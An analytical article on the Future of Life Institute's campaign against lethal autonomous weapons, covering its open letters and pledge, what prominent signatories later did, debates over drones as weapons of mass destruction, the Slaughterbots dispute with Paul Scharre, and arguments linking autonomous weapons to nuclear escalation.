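# The Future of Life Institute's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons and its rationale

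## Autonomous weapons, the institute and its three public appeals

An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations usually call the kind that kills people a "lethal autonomous weapon". The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a pre-set description. It excludes cruise missiles, which steer themselves over long distances but hit targets people have already chosen, and remotely piloted drones, whose operators decide when to fire.

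Some weapons can be either autonomous or human-controlled, depending on their settings. In an NPR interview carried by the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2015), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of sentry robots in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, which can spot and track a person two miles away. In one mode the robot needs a human's approval before it shoots, but a person can flip a switch to let it shoot by itself.

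The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, now its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among its founders in 2014. The movement against autonomous weapons is older than FLI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was already active in 2013.

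Both groups have aimed much of their effort at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal even if an appeal has persuaded a hundred others to support it. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017.

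### The 2015 letter

The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH. Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, announced it in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI hosts the text, verifies signatures and keeps the list of signatories, while Walsh handled the press. The letter is more accurately described as a researchers' letter with organizational support from FLI, though people often call it FLI's letter.

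The signatories ask for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Limiting the ban to "offensive" weapons could still allow systems that shoot down incoming missiles. "Meaningful human control" is a disputed standard of how much a person must understand and decide before a weapon uses force, and the letter does not define it. A government could probably endorse this wording and keep many of the weapons it already had.

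Their main reason was the danger of an arms race. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, a race was "virtually inevitable" and would end with weapons cheap enough to reach terrorists. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the army that owns them, but argued that fewer casualties would make it easier to go to war.

Another reason the signatories gave was that few AI researchers want to build weapons, much as few chemists or biologists want to make poison gas or spread disease. They added that researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field by doing so", since that could set off a "major public backlash against AI" and deprive society of the technology's benefits. Russell made the same case to NPR, saying that the idea of robots that track and kill people is "repulsive" and could turn the public against AI research and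 robots in general.

Someone who doubts that these weapons would lead to massacres can still accept the backlash argument. It also explains why the signatories wanted a ban rather than just a promise to abstain, since a researcher's own refusal does not prevent damage to the field if that damage comes from what other people build. But the argument is a forecast about public opinion, supported only by an analogy. The signatories named no civilian science that had lost public support because of its military uses, though nuclear energy might have been an example. The chemists and biologists they cited show scientists backing treaties, not the public turning against chemistry.

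The number of signatures varies by date because the list stayed open. At the launch, Tegmark reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others. Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced an early list of 20,171 names, made up of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. By 15 January 2016 the researchers numbered 3,037, according to an update to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The counter on FLI's page showed 34,378 signatures in 2026. Researchers made up only about 15% of the early list, so the letter is evidence of the opinion of roughly 3,000 experts, not 20,000 or 34,000.

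Those 3,000 were still an influential group. They included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, as well as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his colleagues. Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk also signed, and most of the press attention went to signatories like them.

### The 2017 letter

Walsh was also a key organiser of a letter from company founders, which he released at IJCAI in Melbourne in August 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, gives the total as 116 founders from 26 countries, though the counter on FLI's page for the letter reads 110. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, signed first. Until then Clearpath had been the only company to call formally for a ban. Other signatories included Musk, Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa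 Suleyman, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind modern AI.

The founders wrote to the states in the CCW's new expert group, whose first meeting had just been cancelled because a few governments had not paid their UN contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they offer their engineers' technical advice and ask the states to look for ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilising effects. The letter ends with a plea to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

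The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, but it is in the headline of the press release, which opens by saying that the founders urge the UN to ban the weapons' use. The release represented Walsh, Gariepy and Russell fairly, since all three call for a ban in the remarks it quotes, but it represented the rest of the 116 less fairly, because they had signed something milder. Journalists have since differed on what was requested. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) described the letter as a request for "strict oversight", while *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* (Tangermann) said that Musk had called on the UN to ban the weapons' development.

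### The 2018 pledge

The letters of 2015 and 2017 ask governments to act, and people who sign them express an opinion but make no promise about their own conduct. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* commits its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" work on such weapons at any stage, from developing and making them to selling and using them.

This time FLI organised the pledge, and Walsh again played a leading part. Tegmark announced it at IJCAI in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 and said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action". Conn (2018) reported for FLI in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed by then.

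Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent company, Google, did not, and neither did SpaceX or Tesla. DeepMind's co-founders Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg signed as individuals, as did Musk and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research.

The signatories argue on moral grounds that machines should not make decisions to kill for which "others – or nobody – will be culpable". Their practical argument is that weapons that take away the risk and difficulty of killing, and make it hard to trace who did it, would destabilise every country. They call on governments to create laws against the weapons, and bind themselves because those laws are "currently" absent. The promise seems meant to last until the laws exist, which they still do not.

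The pledge has no means of enforcement. Nobody monitors the signatories, who need not report anything and face no penalty or expulsion if they break their word. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) collects signatories' reasons for joining and mentions no checks either. Conn's press release defines the weapons covered as those that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision, which excludes remotely piloted drones and systems that only defend against other weapons. But "support" is not defined, so it is unclear whether a signatory may sell general-purpose software to an army.

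That leaves reputational pressure, which can work. Earlier in 2018 dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm on AI-based missiles. Meyer reported that KAIST denied working on killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". A similar boycott of Google would be harder to organise.

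### What prominent signatories did next

In February 2025 Google removed a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had covered weapons, from its AI principles (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The section had also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" instead (The Star, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*). Hassabis, who had signed all three appeals, co-wrote the blog post that justified the change.

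A Business Standard columnist found it troubling that Hassabis, of all people, had signed the post. In an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis replied, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said the benefits of any military use would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm".

Removing the rule did not break the pledge, because Google had never signed it and deleting a company rule is not the same as working on a weapon. The rule was also much broader than the pledge, since it covered weapons in general. But DeepMind had promised not to work on one kind of weapon, and its parent company no longer had a public rule to back that promise.

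The campaign was tested in 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused. In April Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, which relayed a report by The Information. The reported terms include a statement that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but they give Google no veto. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The company maintains that it has a red line against AI for autonomous weapons.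 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends on the undefined word "support". On a narrow reading, a supplier supports a weapon only by knowingly contributing to it, and the reports of the deal do not show the Pentagon using Google's models to choose and kill people. On a broader reading, a company that hands over its technology for any lawful purpose and gives up the power to refuse supports whatever follows. Turner pointed out to colleagues that lawful purposes include building lethal autonomous weapons. The broader reading is closer to ordinary usage. If a chemical firm sold precursors on those terms, few people would say it had kept a promise not to support chemical weapons. But a firm verdict would require classified facts about how the models are used.

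Google's record is mixed. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, even though its submission had succeeded. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

Turner resigned over the Pentagon deal and gave his account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He had written a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, did not act on it before Google signed. In the essay's Substack version, published under the name TurnTrout, he listed three honest options for the pledge's signatories at Google: explain, renounce the pledge, or quit.

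Jeff Dean did something like the last of these, though perhaps for a different reason. During the Anthropic dispute he wrote that his position had not changed since he signed the pledge, according to AI Directory, a listings site. In March he joined more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees in a court brief backing Anthropic (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic*). Turner had also asked him to use his standing to stop Google's own deal, and does not think he did. Dean left Google in August. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but concedes that no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest, so a protest resignation looks less likely.

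Turner was also disappointed in Russell. He writes that at a conference in Paris in February, Russell agreed to seek a statement in support of Anthropic from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs. Russell called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" from the stage, and the association promised its members a poll, but neither the poll nor the statement ever came. The pledge doesn't require anyone to speak up, so Russell's silence did not breach it. But Turner's account, which is only one side of the story, suggests that even the man who conceived the 2015 letter would not reliably apply the public pressure that an unenforced promise depends on.

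Musk's case is harder to defend. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered the drone-swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The aim is software that turns a spoken order into instructions for many drones at once. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* explains that the later of the contest's five phases extend to acquiring targets and finally to engaging them. OpenAI, which takes part through a partner, limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and stayed out of target selection and weapons integration, but SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the entire project.

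Musk made the pledge as an individual and SpaceX did not, but that is a poor excuse, because a chief executive whose company develops a weapon participates in its development in any ordinary sense. A better defence is that the pledge may not cover this weapon. It does not apply if a person names each target and the swarm only works out how to reach it, because a human has then decided who dies. If the spoken order merely releases the swarm to find and attack people, the pledge applies and Musk has broken it. The published descriptions of the contest do not make clear which the Pentagon wants. Neither The Decoder nor Tangermann reports any explanation from Musk.

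Since then he has moved closer to military planning. In a speech on 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named him a co-director of Project Meridian, a study of the technology American forces will need in future wars. The other directors are Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reported that Hegseth's memo listed autonomy among the fields to cover and that Hegseth asked for ways to start developing, testing and fielding new weapons. In the same speech Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command and spoke of the need for "mass drones". Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, objected that Meridian puts contractors in charge of planning purchases from which they stand to profit.

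Musk does not break a promise about lethal autonomous weapons by co-directing a study, but doing so is hard to reconcile with his signing a text that calls for stigmatising them. The findings are due by 28 January 2027. If they recommend weapons that choose human targets on their own, Musk will have supported the development of such weapons in the plain sense of the pledge.

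## The argument that cheap autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction

The signatories of the 2015 letter, published on the Future of Life Institute's site, feared an arms race mainly because they thought it would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear bombs, they wrote, these weapons need no "costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". Once one major power built them, every other significant military could follow, and mass production would make them cheap. Some would then reach the black market, where the buyers would include terrorists, dictators who want to control their own people, and warlords who want to wipe out an ethnic group.

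The point about materials is the strongest part of this argument. Governments can watch for uranium enrichment, but a small drone consists of parts that electronics suppliers sell to almost anyone. It is less certain that the weapons would pass from army depots to the black market. Rifles often do, but fighter jets almost never do because they are bulky, rare and useless without a trained crew. A drone that fits in a hand and flies itself is more like a rifle, since it is easy to move and needs no crew.

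The Kalashnikov is a poor model of mass destruction, though, because each rifle needs someone to fire it, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many gunmen. The signatories did not use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". A campaigner from the Stop Killer Robots coalition used it a week later, in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, but on the grounds that autonomous weapons fighting one another would behave unpredictably and devastate civilians. Russell and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, made a more specific argument.

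### Aguirre's calculation

The term "weapon of mass destruction" usually refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 Aguirre proposed a different test, based on whether a single person, acting through the weapon, can directly kill many people with very little support. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail this test because deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. Autonomous weapons can pass it because software picks the targets and one person can launch a thousand drones as easily as one. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that if a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees by running the same loop of code on more hardware.

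Aguirre then put a price on it. He described a slaughterbot as a micro-drone, a bullet and some smartphone components, and supposed that mass production could bring the cost down to $100. If half of the drones succeed, each death takes two of them and costs $200. He doubled that to allow for delivery:

cost per death = price × delivery factor ÷ success rate = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million and take 200,000 drones, which Aguirre thought could plausibly fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, or a third of a litre per drone, so the drones would have to be tiny and tightly packed.

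For comparison, Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. He put the cost of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. At $80 million, a warhead would also cost $400 per death, so a state that already has the bomb would gain little by switching to autonomous weapons. But a government that could never afford the billions to develop a nuclear weapon might find $40 million.

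Aguirre's figures for the drones are all assumptions. Neither the $100 price nor the 50% success rate comes from an existing weapon, and a success rate that high implies that the victims have no effective defence. If a drone instead cost $1,000, and defences and bad luck stopped nine out of ten, each death would cost $10,000, and killing 100,000 people would take a million drones and $1 billion. Many states could still afford that, but a terrorist group could hardly pay for so many drones or hide them.

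A critic who answered Aguirre at the time doubted that the drones could do so much damage at any price. The $100 micro-drones then on sale had a range of around 100 metres, and models that could fly for kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles, the rest would take cover once the explosions started, and the batteries would soon run out. Aguirre replied that the objection assumed attack methods would improve little and people would be willing to defend every soft target, which would be a heavy burden. But he agreed to a claim that is narrower and easier to defend than the one in the 2015 letter: for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, the greater danger is smaller states that make or buy the weapons, rather than a rogue terrorist organisation. Terrorists might get them later from a state, much as Hezbollah received weapons from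 Syria.

Aguirre also expects people to use these weapons more readily than nuclear ones. Drones can leave buildings standing, so a conqueror can still live in the city. Their users can select victims by uniform, language, ethnic group or a face found on the internet, which makes it easier for them to believe that the dead deserved it. The drones are also safe to transport and hard to detect, and their attacks are harder to trace. This part of the argument is more persuasive than the arithmetic because it holds even if the drones cost far more than $100.

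He worries less about autonomous weapons that attack crewed vehicles and military installations, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate and any huge-scale damage would fall mostly on an enemy's armed forces. He considers weapons that attack other weapons, such as automatic missile defences on ships, mostly uncontroversial, apart from their possible effect on nuclear deterrence. Russell similarly suggested in the interview with Crowder that a treaty might ban anti-personnel weapons but still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or air combat, where the potential for mass killing is smaller.

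### The film and the dispute over it

Russell had the idea for *Slaughterbots* after a senior US defence official assured him that, according to the department's experts, autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline, a production company developed the script, and FLI paid for the film, which came out in November 2017.

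In the film, which lasts just under eight minutes, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges a hand and blows a hole in a dummy's skull. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At Aguirre's figure of $400 per death, $25 million would kill 62,500 people, which is half of a city of 125,000. The drone's lethality is realistic. In 2018 a Swiss government centre fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

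FLI's 2021 sequel, *if human: kill()*, shows drones and armed robots attacking protesters and police, helping bank robbers and assassinating scientists, according to Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021). These scenes are frightening and perhaps more likely than a massacre using a container-load of weapons, but the crimes they show need only a few machines, so they do little to support the claim that cheap autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction.

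The best-known critic of the first film was Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in full, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology exists, but argued that the plot depends on four assumptions: governments mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody has an effective defence, governments lose control of military-grade weapons, and terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes this passage with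 approval.

Scharre pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. His answer to the film's larger drones, which blast through a wall to let the small ones in, was more than one layer of protection. He doubted that a ban would help, because terrorists can already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and no treaty can take that technology away from them. He also thought it unclear whether a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they are fairly discriminate.

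Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn of FLI and Tegmark replied in the magazine in January 2018. They still found it "plausible" that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. They also argued that Scharre's view of bans was inconsistent with history. Russell had already given Crowder the example of chemical weapons, whose recipes anyone can find online. People can still make them, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who their customers are.

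Russell knew of no defence that worked against a swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time. Defensive swarms might work, but they would have to be in place everywhere someone might attack. Chicken wire also protects only the places where people have put it up. Armies can manage that better than cities can. Both sides in Ukraine have hung nets over roads near the front, but few cities would cover their streets in peacetime.

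The two sides were closer on terrorism than the tone of the exchange suggests. Russell told Crowder that anyone attacking with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. So he and Scharre both thought that terrorists could carry out small attacks regardless of any treaty. They disagreed about whether states would produce the weapons in enormous numbers and then lose track of them. In a closing note excerpted in CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible and differed over politics and how institutions react.

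Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, also expected more attacks like two that non-state groups had recently carried out, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi tanker. He thought future attacks would be larger and more autonomous, but did not think they would reach the scale of mass destruction. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* gave reasons that support this view, arguing that no violent group today matches the technical skill of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made nerve gas in the 1990s, and that a drone massacre would also take money, time and factories.

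Scharre seems to have the stronger argument about terrorists, but his confidence about states is less convincing. A government could make the film's premise come true without losing control of its drones, by using them to terrorise a neighbour or a minority.

### Whether a ban is wise, and whether machines could spare civilians

An earlier argument took place in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015, days after the researchers' letter appeared. Ackerman (2015), in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, argued that nobody would be able to prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so people should work on making them ethical. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reported that the real question for Ackerman was whether such robots could do better in combat than armed humans and cause fewer casualties. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended the ban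 in *IEEE Spectrum* soon afterwards.

The ban on chemical weapons is a reasonable answer to the claim that banning autonomous weapons is futile, but the comparison makes the campaign's case look stronger than it is. Armies gave up poison gas partly because it was not very useful to them. If autonomous drones win battles, governments will be much more reluctant to give them up.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. Soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, frustration, bad training or pleasure in killing. A robot has no such emotions and no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a person's identity is uncertain. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and it might report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it. Arkin argued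 that if robots eventually obeyed the laws of war better than people do, there might be a moral duty to use them. He admitted that the technical problems were profound, including how to recognise a fighter who is wounded or surrendering. He did not oppose a ban in principle, but thought a moratorium made more sense while research continued.

One reply from FLI's side is the 2015 letter's statement that AI can protect civilians in many ways "without creating new tools for killing people". Russell gave intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defence as examples. Another reply, from Aguirre, is that soldiers sometimes refuse criminal orders. Replacing them with machines would remove that safeguard unless the machines could disobey, which would create a new danger.

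Russell also argued that it is far easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that kills lawfully, which may be the best reply to Arkin. He told Crowder that a slaughterbot would need to be only 90% reliable, and that "even 50 percent would be fine", but no law-abiding army could accept such error rates. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still considered frontier AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Murderers can therefore use the technology well before it meets Arkin's standard. Arkin's robots might one day save lives if careful armies use them, but the same ability to tell people apart would let someone else target an ethnic group.

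### The evidence from battlefields

Drones have killed many people in Ukraine, usually while a human pilot watched through a camera. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones in and around Kherson. Those pilots could see whom they were attacking. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered their drones, and their conduct supports Arkin's low opinion of human soldiers.

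Other drones have automated terminal guidance. The operator chooses a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. These drones are not autonomous weapons in FLI's sense either, because a person still chooses what to hit. But they already contain much of the technology that autonomous weapons need, and jamming gives both armies a reason to automate the choice of target as well.

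A Russian drone may have selected its own target in July 2026, when it hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion column, relays findings by Ukrainian investigators and other experts, as reported in *The New York Times*. The drone had no parts for remote piloting. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and software on a commercial Nvidia chip then reportedly selected the object to strike.

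If that is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and its chip supports the letter's point about materials. Nothing in the account suggests that it was searching for people, as the slaughterbots in the film do. Aguirre would presumably class it with weapons aimed at installations. He considered those less worrying because their targets would more often be military, but this drone hit a petrol station.

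The best-known case in Africa is from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that one had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a statement from 21 November, Tegmark said, "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors." He named no case. The Associated Press reported the same day, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that according to activists, drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed. Tegmark's claim about civilian deaths is defensible if "slaughterbot" can mean any autonomous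 weapon, and Zaporizhzhia would be an example. If the word keeps the meaning FLI gave it, a small, cheap drone that hunts people, the reported cases do not show slaughterbots killing civilians.

The forecasts have therefore been only partly right. The arms race is real. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to Gulf News. But neither the mass-produced drones that recognise and kill individuals nor a black market in them has appeared. In 2017 Russell guessed that a crash programme could build such drones in less than two years. No government is known to have tried, so their absence is better evidence of what armies want than of what engineers can build. So far, events have been closer to Scharre's forecast than to the film.

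The 2026 war against Iran complicates the argument in another way. Analysts told Agence France-Presse that the United States had used autonomous weapons there, but the larger change was in how it found targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, which AI had helped to generate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked whether the people supervising such systems exercise real judgement or just rubber-stamp their recommendations. Aguirre's definition depends on how many people it takes to kill on a large scale. If a small staff can approve a thousand strikes a day, that number has already fallen sharply, even though a human still approves each strike.

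## How the institute connects autonomous weapons to existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A drone attack that killed 100,000 people would be a terrible crime, but humanity would recover from it. So it is not obvious why an institute that warns about extinction has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

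Part of the explanation is that FLI's remit is wider than extinction. FLI's *Our mission* describes the goal as reducing "large-scale harm and existential risk" from the misuse of powerful technologies, and lists "militarized AI" among its current concerns, next to advanced AI and nuclear war. Mass killing by drones is large-scale harm, so the campaign would fit the mission even if it did nothing to prevent extinction. FLI's leaders also object on moral grounds. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark called fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty".

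FLI wanted the support of effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, but its staff had the impression that many of them doubted the issue mattered much. Aguirre replied to these sceptics at length in 2020. Besides the argument about weapons of mass destruction, he gave two reasons that bear on existential risk: fighting between machines could escalate into a nuclear war, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

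### How a clash between machines could grow

Tegmark had already written about lucky escapes from nuclear war in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges near Cuba to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days, and the captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five and reported a false alarm. He was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames. Tegmark wonders what would have happened if an AI system had followed the protocol in Petrov's place.

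These are good reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they apply less to drones. They also don't show that people are reliably the safer choice, since the captain who wanted to fire the torpedo was human too. Tegmark's own third example counts against human control. In 1988 a confusing computer display led the captain of the USS *Vincennes* to mistake an Iranian airliner for a diving fighter jet, and he approved shooting it down, killing all 290 people on board.

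Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear war even if no one automates nuclear weapons. When two armies field autonomous weapons designed to fight each other, each commander wants to be able to predict his own machines. But the enemy may then be able to predict them too and set traps, so engineers have a reason to make them flexible and surprising. Each side also gains by reacting faster than the other, so a side that slowed its machines down to let people think would be at a disadvantage. The two sets of machines would likely respond to each other in ways that nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to step in. The fighting could therefore spread before either government had decided to start a war, and if both had nuclear weapons, it could end in a nuclear exchange.

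One reader disputed the premise that a weapon must be unpredictable to be hard to exploit. In computer security, behaviour that designers do not understand is usually a weakness, and they randomise only a few well-understood things, such as where a program sits in memory. An army could similarly vary its drones' flight paths while fixing the rules on when they may fire. That would reduce the conflict between control and unpredictability, though it would not solve the problem of speed.

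### Aguirre's calculation

Aguirre used a simple model to compare the lives of soldiers with the risk of nuclear war. A war fought by people kills N soldiers and has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines replace the soldiers, the N deaths disappear but the probability becomes Py. The expected deaths are:

with soldiers: N + Pn × M

with machines: Py × M

Aguirre mistakenly gave the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N). Subtracting the first line from the second gives (Py − Pn) × M − N, so machines are the worse choice only if Py − Pn is greater than N/M. In his version, any rise in probability makes machines the worse choice. If the two probabilities were equal, his version would show no difference between the options, although the machines would have spared N soldiers.

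His conclusion holds because the threshold is very low. If the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, N/M is 0.00005. Replacing the soldiers would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. The threshold stays low even if a nuclear war would kill fewer people. Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke, researchers connected with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries. With that figure for M, the threshold is about 0.018 percentage points.

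A critic compared the lives that autonomous weapons might save worldwide with the deaths that a higher risk of nuclear war would cause. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre had cited estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, with 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year. Using mid-range figures of 10% and 4 billion, an increase in the probability from 10% to just under 10.02% would cancel out the lives saved. Using the figures most favourable to autonomous weapons, 0.5% and 1 billion, the probability would have to rise to about 0.565%. The critic accepted that nuclear escalation mattered more than the lives saved directly, but thought Aguirre's illustration of a one-tenth increase in the risk was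 too pessimistic.

All this assumes that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely, which neither the model nor the figures can establish. By the same arithmetic, if they lowered the probability by 0.005 percentage points, they would save 50,000 lives in expectation, in addition to the soldiers they replaced. The dispute is therefore about whether Py is higher or lower than Pn, and there is little evidence on that.

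The best support for a rise in risk comes from Scharre, who agreed with the campaign on this point despite having ridiculed *Slaughterbots*. He concluded in his doctoral dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability, because they might kill people unintentionally. Aguirre added that the weapons would make it cheaper and less risky to attack another country. Aguirre's critic asked how the same weapons could be both likely to cause escalation and free of risk for their users. Both can be true if governments underestimate the danger, but then the argument depends on them making that mistake.

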